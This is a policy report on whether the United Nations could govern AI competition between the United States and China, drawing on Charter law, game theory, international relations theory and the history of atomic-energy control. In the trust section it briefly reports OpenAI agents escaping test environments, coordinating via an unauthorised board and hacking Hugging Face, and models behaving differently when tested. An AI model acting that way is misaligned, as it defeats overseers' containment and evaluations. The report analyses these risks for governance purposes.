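# Could the United Nations Govern AI Competition and Build Trust Between Rival States?

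## What is the UN being asked to do about AI, and what powers does it have?

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of 193 states, founded in 1945 to keep international peace and help governments work together on problems that cross borders. Artificial intelligence (AI) became a major topic there only recently. In 2022, five delegations raised it in the General Assembly's annual debate. In September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States and China lead the field and are rivals, and rules that only one of them followed would not restrain the other. Both belong to the UN, as does nearly every other state, which is one reason many governments look there for common rules.

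### The competition

Training and running frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, takes very large amounts of compute (chips and computing time). Most of the world's known compute is in the United States. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed, examined the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025 and found that the United States had 75% of their computing power, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, found about the same American share. The leading system in that study, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025. Its hardware had cost about $7 billion, and it needed as much power as 250,000 households.

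These shares exclude any cluster that a government keeps secret, and they can shift quickly because the performance of AI supercomputers was doubling every nine months. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to results. According to the Scientific Panel's report, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. China thus had a fifth of the American computing power but well over half as many notable models, though this count does not measure how capable each model was.

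Private companies produced 91% of the year's notable models. This is awkward for the UN because its members are states. The most important decisions, such as when to release a model and with what safeguards, are largely up to firms that have no seat at the UN and no obligations to it.

### The requests

On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry were driving an uncontrolled race in AI. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards needed against those risks. He also wants a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight and accountability for companies. He repeated an older call for a binding treaty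 on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

Two months earlier, the Council had heard proposals from people who build the technology, as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what frontier systems can do, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share news of vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that let states verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company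 that hosts AI models for others to download, asked for mandatory sharing of the full records of what AI agents do (agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools). He also warned against narratives built on fear and argued for open-source tools that spread capability more widely.

Company heads who ask for common standards are partly acting in their own interest, because the standards would also bind their competitors. Their support still weakens the objection that the industry would refuse any international rule.

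Some proposals would take much more power to carry out than others. Governments can define an AI incident by meeting and agreeing on a text. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio also called for licensing of frontier AI. Licensing needs an authority that can refuse a company a license, and at present only national governments (or a body to which they hand that authority) can do so.

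### Trust in states and trust in systems

Much of what the speakers asked for is meant to make up for missing trust, and the word covers two separate problems.

One question is whether a rival state will keep its promises. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). If a Chinese company then lost control of a system and it entered foreign networks, Beijing would have to warn Washington even though the warning would be embarrassing and might reveal what the system can do. If no warning came, Washington would have to guess whether nothing had happened or Beijing was hiding something. Beijing would have to make the same guess about American companies. The published terms give little help, because by mid-November neither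 government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

The other problem is whether AI systems behave as their makers and governments declare. In July 2026 a swarm of autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation, which cites a brief by the Scientific Panel. If Washington had promised that month that American systems under test would stay inside their test environments, the promise would have been false, even if sincere. Better testing would only partly solve this. The Scientific Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions. It also reported that models may recognise when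 they are being tested and may perform differently as a result, so an inspector acting in good faith could wrongly pass a system.

The two problems make each other worse. A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its networks cannot easily tell an accident from an attack. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026 that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a state-run database of health statistics. Australia, an American ally, has much more reason to accept an innocent explanation than China would if it found the same agent in one of its own databases.

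Three diplomatic terms recur below. A *norm* is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is legally binding. Guterres, for example, is trying to establish the norm that only humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. *Verification* means checking whether a party keeps an agreement, by methods the other parties accept. Bengio told the Security Council in September 2025 that agreements on AI need to be verifiable "because countries may not trust each other" (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). A *confidence-building measure* is a step such as a hotline, a notification or a data exchange that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its forces. The American-Chinese incident channel is one of these, and it does not limit what either country may build.

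### What each UN instrument can compel

The UN's powers come from its Charter, the treaty that every member has accepted. The Charter gives the UN no general power to make law, and the UN's organs differ widely in what they can require of a government.

The **General Assembly** gives each of the UN's 193 members one vote. It may discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter, including arms regulation, and make recommendations to states (Articles 10 to 14). A recommendation on peace and security needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and even then no state is obliged to follow it. If the Assembly asked the United States and China to open their AI laboratories to inspectors, both could lawfully decline. The Assembly has firm powers inside the organisation, where it approves the budget, divides the cost among the members, and may create subsidiary bodies. In 2025 it created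 the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states. When a question calls for action, however, Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer it to the Security Council.

The **Security Council** can bind every UN member, because under Article 25 of the Charter all members agree to accept and carry out its decisions. It has fifteen seats, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Its strongest powers are in Chapter VII. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations and communications (Article 41), and if those are inadequate it may take military action (Article 42). The Charter does not list what counts as a threat, so its text does not rule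 out AI. France, which convened the September 2026 meeting, argued that AI is a matter for the Council because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. In law, the Council could order every state to stop supplying chips to a country whose AI programme it judged a threat to peace.

**Treaties** bind only the states that join them. The UN can call a conference, prepare a draft and keep the register, but each government decides whether to ratify. Article 102 requires members to register every treaty and international agreement they conclude, and a party cannot invoke an unregistered one before a UN organ. A binding AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore have to be registered with the UN even if the UN had no part in negotiating it. A treaty can go much further than an Assembly resolution, since its parties may accept inspections, reporting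 duties or a court's jurisdiction.

**Specialised agencies** are created by their own treaties, which set their powers. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), for example, included a workshop on AI testing and benchmarks in its Geneva summit of July 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*), but it has no authority to make a company hand over a model for testing. Article 59 of the UN Charter allows the UN to start negotiations for a new agency, which is one legal route to an agency for AI. The Charter describes the work of such agencies as economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related matters, and does not mention security. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites, is a related organisation rather than a specialised agency, with its own statute and a separate agreement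 with the UN.

The **Secretary-General** cannot give orders to states. Article 99 allows the Secretary-General to bring to the Security Council any matter that may threaten international peace, and Article 100 forbids the office to take instructions from governments. In practice, the office's main asset is its ability to bring parties together and raise a subject with them. This helps when two governments want to talk and neither wants to be seen asking, but not when one of them prefers not to come.

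None of these instruments normally applies directly to companies. Charter obligations fall on states, and Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when the Security Council is applying enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Guterres's demand that AI makers be held accountable can therefore succeed only if their home governments take it up.

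### Why the Council cannot bind the United States or China against their will

A Security Council decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes out of fifteen, and Article 27(3) requires those nine to include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can therefore veto a proposal by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. By long-standing practice, an abstention does not count as a veto.

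The United States and China could each veto Security Council sanctions against their own AI industries. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only in decisions under Chapter VI, which deals with peaceful settlement, and under one paragraph on regional arrangements. The duty does not extend to Chapter VII, which contains the binding enforcement measures. A permanent member could also veto measures to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. Members must comply with the court's judgments in cases to which they are parties, but if one refuses, the other side's recourse is to the Security Council. Abolishing the veto would require an amendment to the Charter, which takes effect only when two thirds of the members have ratified it, including all five permanent members.

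The obstacle is a practical one. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, told the Council at the September meeting that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance". Even without the veto, a Council that outvoted the United States or China could order sanctions but would still have to find governments willing to impose them on one of the world's two largest economies.

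The Security Council is much better placed to extend an agreement between the United States and China to other countries than to force one on them. With the votes of its five permanent members and any four others, it can impose a duty on all 193 UN member states. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, that duty would prevail over conflicting obligations in other treaties. If Washington and Beijing agreed to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, the Council could make the ban binding on every member state in a single vote, provided that France, Russia and the United Kingdom did not object.

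### A test of effectiveness

Governments ignore some binding obligations and follow some recommendations, so the legal powers set out above cannot settle whether a UN role would work. This report judges a body by whether states behave differently because it exists. Meetings, reports and adopted texts may help bring about that change, but this report does not count them as success on their own.

American policy offers an example of what would meet the test. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 that created a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. A change in American licensing law would meet the test if there were good evidence that a UN standard or a UN-brokered agreement had caused it. Bengio's call for licensing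 in the Council chamber, three months after the order, does not meet it by itself. Smaller changes would also count, such as a government sharing a warning it would otherwise have kept to itself or admitting a foreign evaluator it would otherwise have turned away.

The difficult part of this test is establishing cause. States tend to sign agreements that require what they already intended to do, so high compliance may show only that the agreement required little. A change may also come from a bilateral deal, a company's own decision or fear after an accident. The test can also miss a real effect, since a norm can discourage some conduct for years before any government visibly gives it up.

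The test also leaves out inclusion, which many UN members value. The Scientific Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. A forum that hears those countries may be worthwhile for the sake of fairness even if Washington and Beijing change nothing as a result, but it would not yet have restrained their competition.

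## Why is restraint in AI hard for rival states, and what could an institution add?

Two rival governments may both prefer that each hold back on frontier AI, yet still race because neither can rely on the other to do so. Political scientists studied this problem during the Cold War, mostly in relation to weapons. Their work helps distinguish cases where trust would be enough from cases where states also need monitoring.

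### The security dilemma

No higher authority enforces the promises states make to one another. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes one result, which is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe and prompt them to respond. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states seldom have such harmless options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy could also threaten German colonies and trade. When Germany built a strong fleet of its own, the British saw it as a threat and often forgot that their own fleet looked threatening to Germany.

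According to Jervis, the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. Frontier AI makes these preparations hard to tell apart. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers, and a foreign government that sees a large new data centre cannot tell which use its owner intends.

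Leaders make matters worse when they assume that others can see their good intentions. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that no country had cause to fear the new NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was evidence of aggressive intent. Jervis also warns against the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, and their conciliatory policy had disastrous results.

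Fear of falling behind has already affected AI policy. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reported that American and Chinese lawmakers were both backing away from stricter rules on large AI systems. Lobbyists in Washington argued that strict safety rules would hand the American lead to China, while some in China said that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. Some of this was surely convenient for companies that already disliked regulation, but the argument worked because neither legislature could be sure that the other country would hold back too.

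### A game with two states

A simple game shows why such fears can prevent two governments from choosing restraint even when both would gain from it. States A and B each choose whether to restrain their frontier AI programmes or to race, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers represent how much each government values each outcome.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
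| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever A expects B to do, A gets one point more by racing than by restraining. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because A would still gain by racing even if it were certain that B would restrain.

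Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2. A government might lower its estimate because it fears losing control of a system built in haste, or because it expects any lead to be short. Restraint is now the best response to restraint, worth 3 rather than 2, though a state whose rival races still does better by racing, which is worth 1 rather than 0. This is an assurance problem, in which each state wants to do whatever the other does and both prefer joint restraint to every other outcome. Jervis illustrates it with Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but who will each leave to chase a rabbit if they suspect that someone else is about to.

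Trust alone can solve an assurance problem. If A believes B will restrain with probability p, restraining gives A an average payoff of 3p, and racing gives 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when p is one half or more. A should therefore restrain if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same, even without a threat of punishment.

The more a state would lose by restraining alone, the more it needs to trust its rival. If restraining alone were worth −4 instead of 0, A would need to be at least 83% confident that B would also restrain. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A starving hunter may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions, while a well-fed one can wait to see what they do. Similarly, a country with strong cyber defences could take more risk in trusting a rival's promise about AI.

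Much of the disagreement about AI agreements is about the value of racing alone. People who expect the first state with very capable systems to dominate the others would put it at 4 or higher, while those who think such systems would endanger the state that built them would put it at 2 or lower. Governments act on their beliefs about these values, so persuasive evidence that a hurried programme endangers the state running it could turn the first game into the second.

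Governments can also overlook the cooperative outcome. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. It set out what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one and if both did, but left out the case in which neither did. An AI strategy that compares only winning the race with losing it also leaves out mutual restraint.

### How good does monitoring have to be?

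States usually face such choices many times. As Keohane explained in *After Hegemony* (1984), a state that breaks an agreement today may therefore lose more from the other side's later retaliation than it gains. The threat of retaliation works only if governments value the future enough and can detect violations.

Suppose the two states agree to restrain and then play the game repeatedly with the original payoffs (3, 1, 4 and 0). Suppose also that a state learns of a violation only through monitoring, which catches each violation with probability q in the round when it occurs and never raises a false alarm. Once a violation is detected, both states race in every later round. The weight a government gives to the next round relative to the present one is d. If d is 0.9, a payoff in the next round is worth 90% as much as the same payoff now.

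A state that cheats gains 4 − 3 = 1 at once. If monitoring catches it, the state gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. The weights on those later rounds are d, d², d³ and so on, which add up to d/(1 − d). Restraint is worthwhile when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 1

Rearranging this gives the lowest chance of detection that will keep a calculating state honest:

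q ≥ (1/d − 1)/2

The same condition applies to a state that plans to cheat in every round until monitoring catches it.

| Weight on the next round (d) | Chance of detection needed per round (q) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 |
| below one third | even certain detection is not enough |

Even quite poor monitoring can keep a patient government honest. When the government's weight on the future, d, is 0.9, a one-in-eighteen chance of detection is enough. The required chance rises steeply as d falls.

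A government's d may be low because it is impatient, or because it doubts that there will be a next round that matters. Retaliation does not deter a state that expects to be beyond its rival's reach by the time the rival finds out. Suppose a government would normally weight the next round at 0.9, but sees an even chance that the present round will settle the contest. Its d falls to 0.45, and the chance of detection needed for deterrence rises from about 0.06 to 0.61.

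Drawing on Charles Lipson, Mearsheimer (1994) similarly argues in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that, in military agreements in general, the threat of "swift, decisive defection" makes states reluctant to rely on later retaliation, since a victim may not survive to retaliate. In the case of AI, governments that expect frontier systems to be extremely powerful have the most to gain from an agreement. But if they also believe that the first to build them will win outright, they need much better monitoring before they can accept one.

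The required chance of detection also depends on the payoffs. At d = 0.5, raising the value of racing alone from 4 to 5 increases the required chance from 0.5 to 1, so detection must be certain. Lowering the value of a joint race from 1 to 0.5, perhaps because both governments have come to fear an accident, reduces the required chance from 0.5 to 0.4.

Dividing a large promise into small ones also helps. Jervis, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, notes that each small step lets each side see whether the other has cooperated and limits what either can gain by cheating. For AI, this would favour frequent checks over a single promise covering several years. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as using thousands of AI chips for several months. If inspectors looked only after such a project had ended, a violator would already have its model.

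The assumption of no false alarms matters because cooperation between two honest states would last only twenty rounds on average if monitoring wrongly reported a violation once in every twenty. An accident, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, could also end cooperation. A milder penalty would let an agreement survive such mistakes but deter less. If the penalty were one round of racing followed by a fresh start, the chance of detection needed at d = 0.9 would rise from 0.06 to 0.56.

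The formula also leaves out the 0 that a state receives when it restrains alone, because it covers only whether a calculating state would cheat. A government unsure of its rival's calculations will care a great deal about how badly cheating could hurt it. It needs warning early enough to protect itself and a good chance of eventually catching the violator.

### What institutions supply

States can watch each other with satellites and spies, and they can retaliate without anyone's permission. Keohane argued that they would still want institutions, by which he meant shared rules and the organisations that support them. He accepted the pessimists' premise that governments are self-interested, but said that such governments often miss bargains that would benefit them all.

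Keohane started from an example associated with the economist Ronald Coase. Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. The laundry could protect itself for $20,000, while the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the factory had a legal right to pollute, the laundry could pay it $15,000 to stop, and both would be better off. This result depends on clear legal rights, full information and costless bargaining. None of these exists between states, and Keohane saw institutions as a way to supply part of what is missing.

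He considered information the most important part. A buyer who cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one will not pay full price for a sound one, so honest sellers lose sales. Similarly, a government gives less weight to a rival's promise when it cannot judge whether the rival means to keep it. A secretariat can give all members the same unbiased information, and agreed rules give them a standard for judging one another's conduct. In the game, better information about violations raises q.

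Keohane also argued that open governments make more convincing partners because outsiders can see how they reach decisions. Foreign officials can see little of how Beijing makes decisions, and they cannot easily observe the private companies that do much of the American work on AI. Even a sincere promise from either government may therefore be hard to believe unless it comes with enough access for others to check it.

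Institutions also make bargaining easier. They provide a place to meet, staff who can prepare a compromise, and general rules that governments need not renegotiate each time. They also link separate issues. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main set of world trade rules after 1947, a discriminatory tariff on a single product violated the agreement and so had consequences for many other negotiations. Such links make reputation matter more, because if a government cheats on one issue, others may refuse to deal with it on the next.

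Sometimes the main obstacle is choosing between workable agreements, rather than preventing cheating, because each side prefers a different one. *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin, 1995) argues that institutions can then provide "constructed focal points", solutions that stand out enough for everyone to settle on them. Washington and Beijing might both be willing to report serious AI incidents but disagree on how serious an incident must be. A definition negotiated by many countries would let them agree without either accepting the other's draft.

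In Keohane's theory, an institution's members still have to punish states that don't comply. He also warned that states with much to gain and little to give are often the keenest to join, and that a scheme fails if strong states stay out. Most UN members have little frontier AI to restrain, so their support for common rules is weak evidence that the leading AI states would follow them. Institutions are also harder to create than to maintain. Keohane thought creating one might take a dominant state, as with the trade and monetary organisations after 1945, or a sudden crisis, as with the International Energy Agency, which governments founded after the oil shock of the 1970s.

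States can sometimes share rules without an organisation to oversee them. *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) emphasises two things that an organisation can add. *Centralisation* gives states a permanent structure and staff to manage their common business. *Independence* gives that staff some freedom to act without instructions from any one government. If the United States used secret intelligence to accuse China of breaking an AI agreement, other countries might dismiss the charge as rivalry. The same finding would be harder to dismiss if it came from inspectors who worked for neither side.

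Independence also has a drawback for powerful states, which may dislike what the staff find. Many intergovernmental bodies do without it. Vabulas and Snidal (2011) examined informal organisations, such as the various G-groups of leading economies, which lack a founding treaty, a permanent secretariat, or both. The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents is more like these than like a UN agency. Two governments can set up such a channel quickly, but if they disagree about what happened, neither has an independent body to turn to. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) argue that the traditional features of formal organisations still have "surprising appeal", including for national ministries and the staff these organisations need to recruit.

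### The realist objection

Realists explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power. Mearsheimer, a leading realist, argues that institutions have very little effect of their own. He says the strongest states design them to preserve or increase their share of power, and that peace depends on other causes. He writes that NATO played a part in preventing a third world war, but he attributes Europe's stability to the balance between American and Soviet power.

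The new AI organisations give this view some support. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen AI bodies and agreements in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. The Western-led ones mostly limit membership, often to states with shared values, and concentrate on rights and safety. WAICO, which China proposed in July 2025, would admit any sovereign state and put development first. The study treats WAICO as a case of a dissatisfied state building a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones, which is behaviour Mearsheimer would expect.

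Mearsheimer also argues that Keohane's theory overlooks *relative gains*. A state may refuse an agreement that would benefit it if its rival would benefit more, because the rival could turn the difference into military strength. He cites research showing that this concern affected even America's dealings with its allies. Michael Mastanduno, for example, found that it shaped American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television, while fear of cheating did not.

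This concern can make restraint much harder to sustain in the game. If each state subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, joint restraint is worth 1.5, racing alone 4 and a joint race 0.5. Cheating then brings an immediate gain of 2.5 instead of 1, and detection lowers the cheater's payoff by only 1 per round instead of 2. At d = 0.9, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from about 0.06 to 0.28. At d = 0.5, even certain detection is not enough to deter it. The same adjustment turns the assurance problem back into a Prisoner's Dilemma, because racing alone is worth 2 and joint restraint only 1.5.

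Keohane and Martin reply that they never expected institutions to work regardless of power. They claim that, for a given balance of power and interests, having an institution makes a difference. They also reject the idea that the theory applies only to economics. Realists say that governments must plan for the worst because they cannot know what others intend. If so, a source of reliable information should be especially valuable in security. Institutions can also show how an agreement's benefits are divided and help even them out over time.

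Mearsheimer's critics also point to the behaviour of governments. In 1990 he predicted that NATO would decline and the European Community would weaken once the Soviet threat was gone, yet five years later both were expanding. States were putting money and prestige into organisations that, in his view, hardly mattered. Ruggie (1995) adds that American policymakers after 1945 had institutional aims, including for the UN, and pursued them against realist opposition. This is good evidence that leaders expect institutions to be useful, but weaker evidence that institutions restrain rivals, since a powerful state may also value them as tools for pursuing its own aims.

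Keohane and Martin answer that concern about relative gains varies with circumstances. They cite Duncan Snidal's finding that it has little effect when the total benefits of cooperation are large or when more than two states are involved. AI fits the second condition poorly because, although many states have an interest in it, the United States and China hold most of the known computing power. Even with perfect monitoring, the two would still disagree about what the limits should be. Beijing would resist a freeze at current levels because it would preserve the American lead, and Washington would resist equal limits because they would remove it.

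Mearsheimer accepts that enemies can reach agreements, as the superpowers did with arms control treaties during the Cold War, when the terms roughly reflect the distribution of power and satisfy worries about cheating. Keohane and Martin accept that institutions cannot help two states whose interests are completely opposed. Jervis (1999), in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, concluded that the two schools differ less over how much conflict there is than over how much of it is unnecessary. If Washington and Beijing are racing mainly because each expects the other to, better information could change what they do. Accurate reports from a UN body would not give either a reason to stop if each wants a lasting lead for its own sake.

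## Why did the UN fail to control atomic energy, and what worked later?

Atomic energy was the first technology the UN tried to govern while rival powers were competing to develop it. In its first resolution, in January 1946, the General Assembly created a UN Atomic Energy Commission and asked it to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons and to protect states that complied from those that cheated. The United States had the only bombs, and the Soviet Union was secretly working on its own. The Commission's members talked for almost four years, and neither country slowed its programme.

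### The American plan

People proposed international control of atomic energy before the bomb was first used. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt mainly saw him as a possible security risk.

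The most detailed plan came in March 1946 from a board of consultants to the US State Department that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, the two officials who oversaw it.

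The consultants thought inspection alone could not keep atomic energy peaceful. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, explains that making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve mostly the same steps. An inspector at a national plant would therefore have to judge what its owner intended to do with the product. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would want to work as policemen, and expected large teams of foreign inspectors to cause friction everywhere, including in the United States.

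They proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority under the UN should own the dangerous activities. It would mine uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do its own weapons research to recognise new dangers early. Countries could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors, under licence. The main advantage was that violations would be obvious. If only the Authority could lawfully run a plutonium plant, any national plutonium plant would break the rules, whatever its owner's intentions. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

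Two of the consultants' technical assumptions were wrong. They believed chemists could "denature" reactor fuel to make it unsuitable for bombs, which is not possible. They also thought usable uranium was rare enough for one agency to control, but prospectors soon found it in many more places.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and the plan he put to the Commission on 14 June 1946 differed from theirs on enforcement. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, the consultants had deliberately left enforcement out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. In his speech, *The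 Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for long debate. He also dropped outright international ownership of mines, which mining executives had lobbied against.

The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the control system was working. But one of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's.

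### The Soviet counter-plan and the deadlock

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed this order. States would first agree to ban the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. Committees would work out how to share scientific information and check compliance, and the veto would remain. The United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could verify that the Soviet Union was not building any.

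Soviet diplomats later slightly softened their position on inspection. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising their delegation, warned that seeming to oppose all verification made them look weak. Foreign Minister Molotov then suggested special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved the idea two days later, according to archive documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Under that arrangement, Moscow could probably have vetoed any action on the inspectors' findings.

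In December 1946 the Commission approved a report based largely on the American plan. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The Council sent the matter back to the Commission, which wrote a second report in 1947 and a third in May 1948 that declared a deadlock. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed approval of all three reports. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, but its resolution was not binding.

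On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and in November the Assembly suspended the Commission's work. By then the American stockpile had grown from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100.

### Why the talks failed

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the American offer to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium supplies. The United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have surveyed Soviet research and uranium, then withdrawn with its bombs intact.

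This problem predated Baruch's plan. Acheson's committee had already stressed, in its letter introducing the consultants' report, that the consultants' plan set no date for ending American bomb production. Gromyko's plan merely shifted the risk to the United States. Dividing a large promise into small steps, as Jervis recommends, works best when each step exposes both sides to a similar loss, and such steps are hard to find when only one side has the weapon.

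Inspection was an even harder problem. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet Union. The Soviets had reason to fear this, since several American generals favoured a preventive war, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening one. Inspections would also have revealed how badly the Second World War had weakened the Soviet Union. International ownership would have reduced the need for inspectors, but only by putting foreigners in charge of part of Soviet industry. Gromyko called this "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

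The veto received far more attention than it deserved, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond, even by going to war, without the Security Council's permission. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed this out at the time. Wu cites the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer's view that Baruch's stance gave Moscow a reason to object unrelated to how control would work.

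Secrecy did more damage, partly by misleading the Americans. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to catch up. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, estimated three or four years, and they were right. Groves could win such arguments because he controlled the secret information and could dismiss his critics as ignorant. His forecast made compromise seem unnecessary. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) quotes Baruch's reasoning: "After all, we've got it and they haven't".

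News of a Soviet spy ring in early 1946 reduced American support for sharing atomic knowledge. Historians disagree about how much this affected policy. Katherine Sibley argues that espionage undermined American trust, while Gregg Herken thinks it mattered less.

Neither the American nor the Soviet government seems to have wanted an agreement very much. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the Truman administration was negotiating only for propaganda. They note that most historians think Baruch offered what he considered the most the United States could safely give, but that Shane Maddock suggests Baruch designed the plan as propaganda.

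Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the talks. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or much less conflict over Europe and Asia. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Historians have less evidence about the Soviet side, but it supports the view that Stalin would have refused even a fairer offer. The United States never tested this by making one.

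### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of this proposal and began work in 1957. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the agency as a weaker version of the Authority planned in 1946. States and companies own the mines and reactors, and the IAEA checks what happens to the nuclear material.

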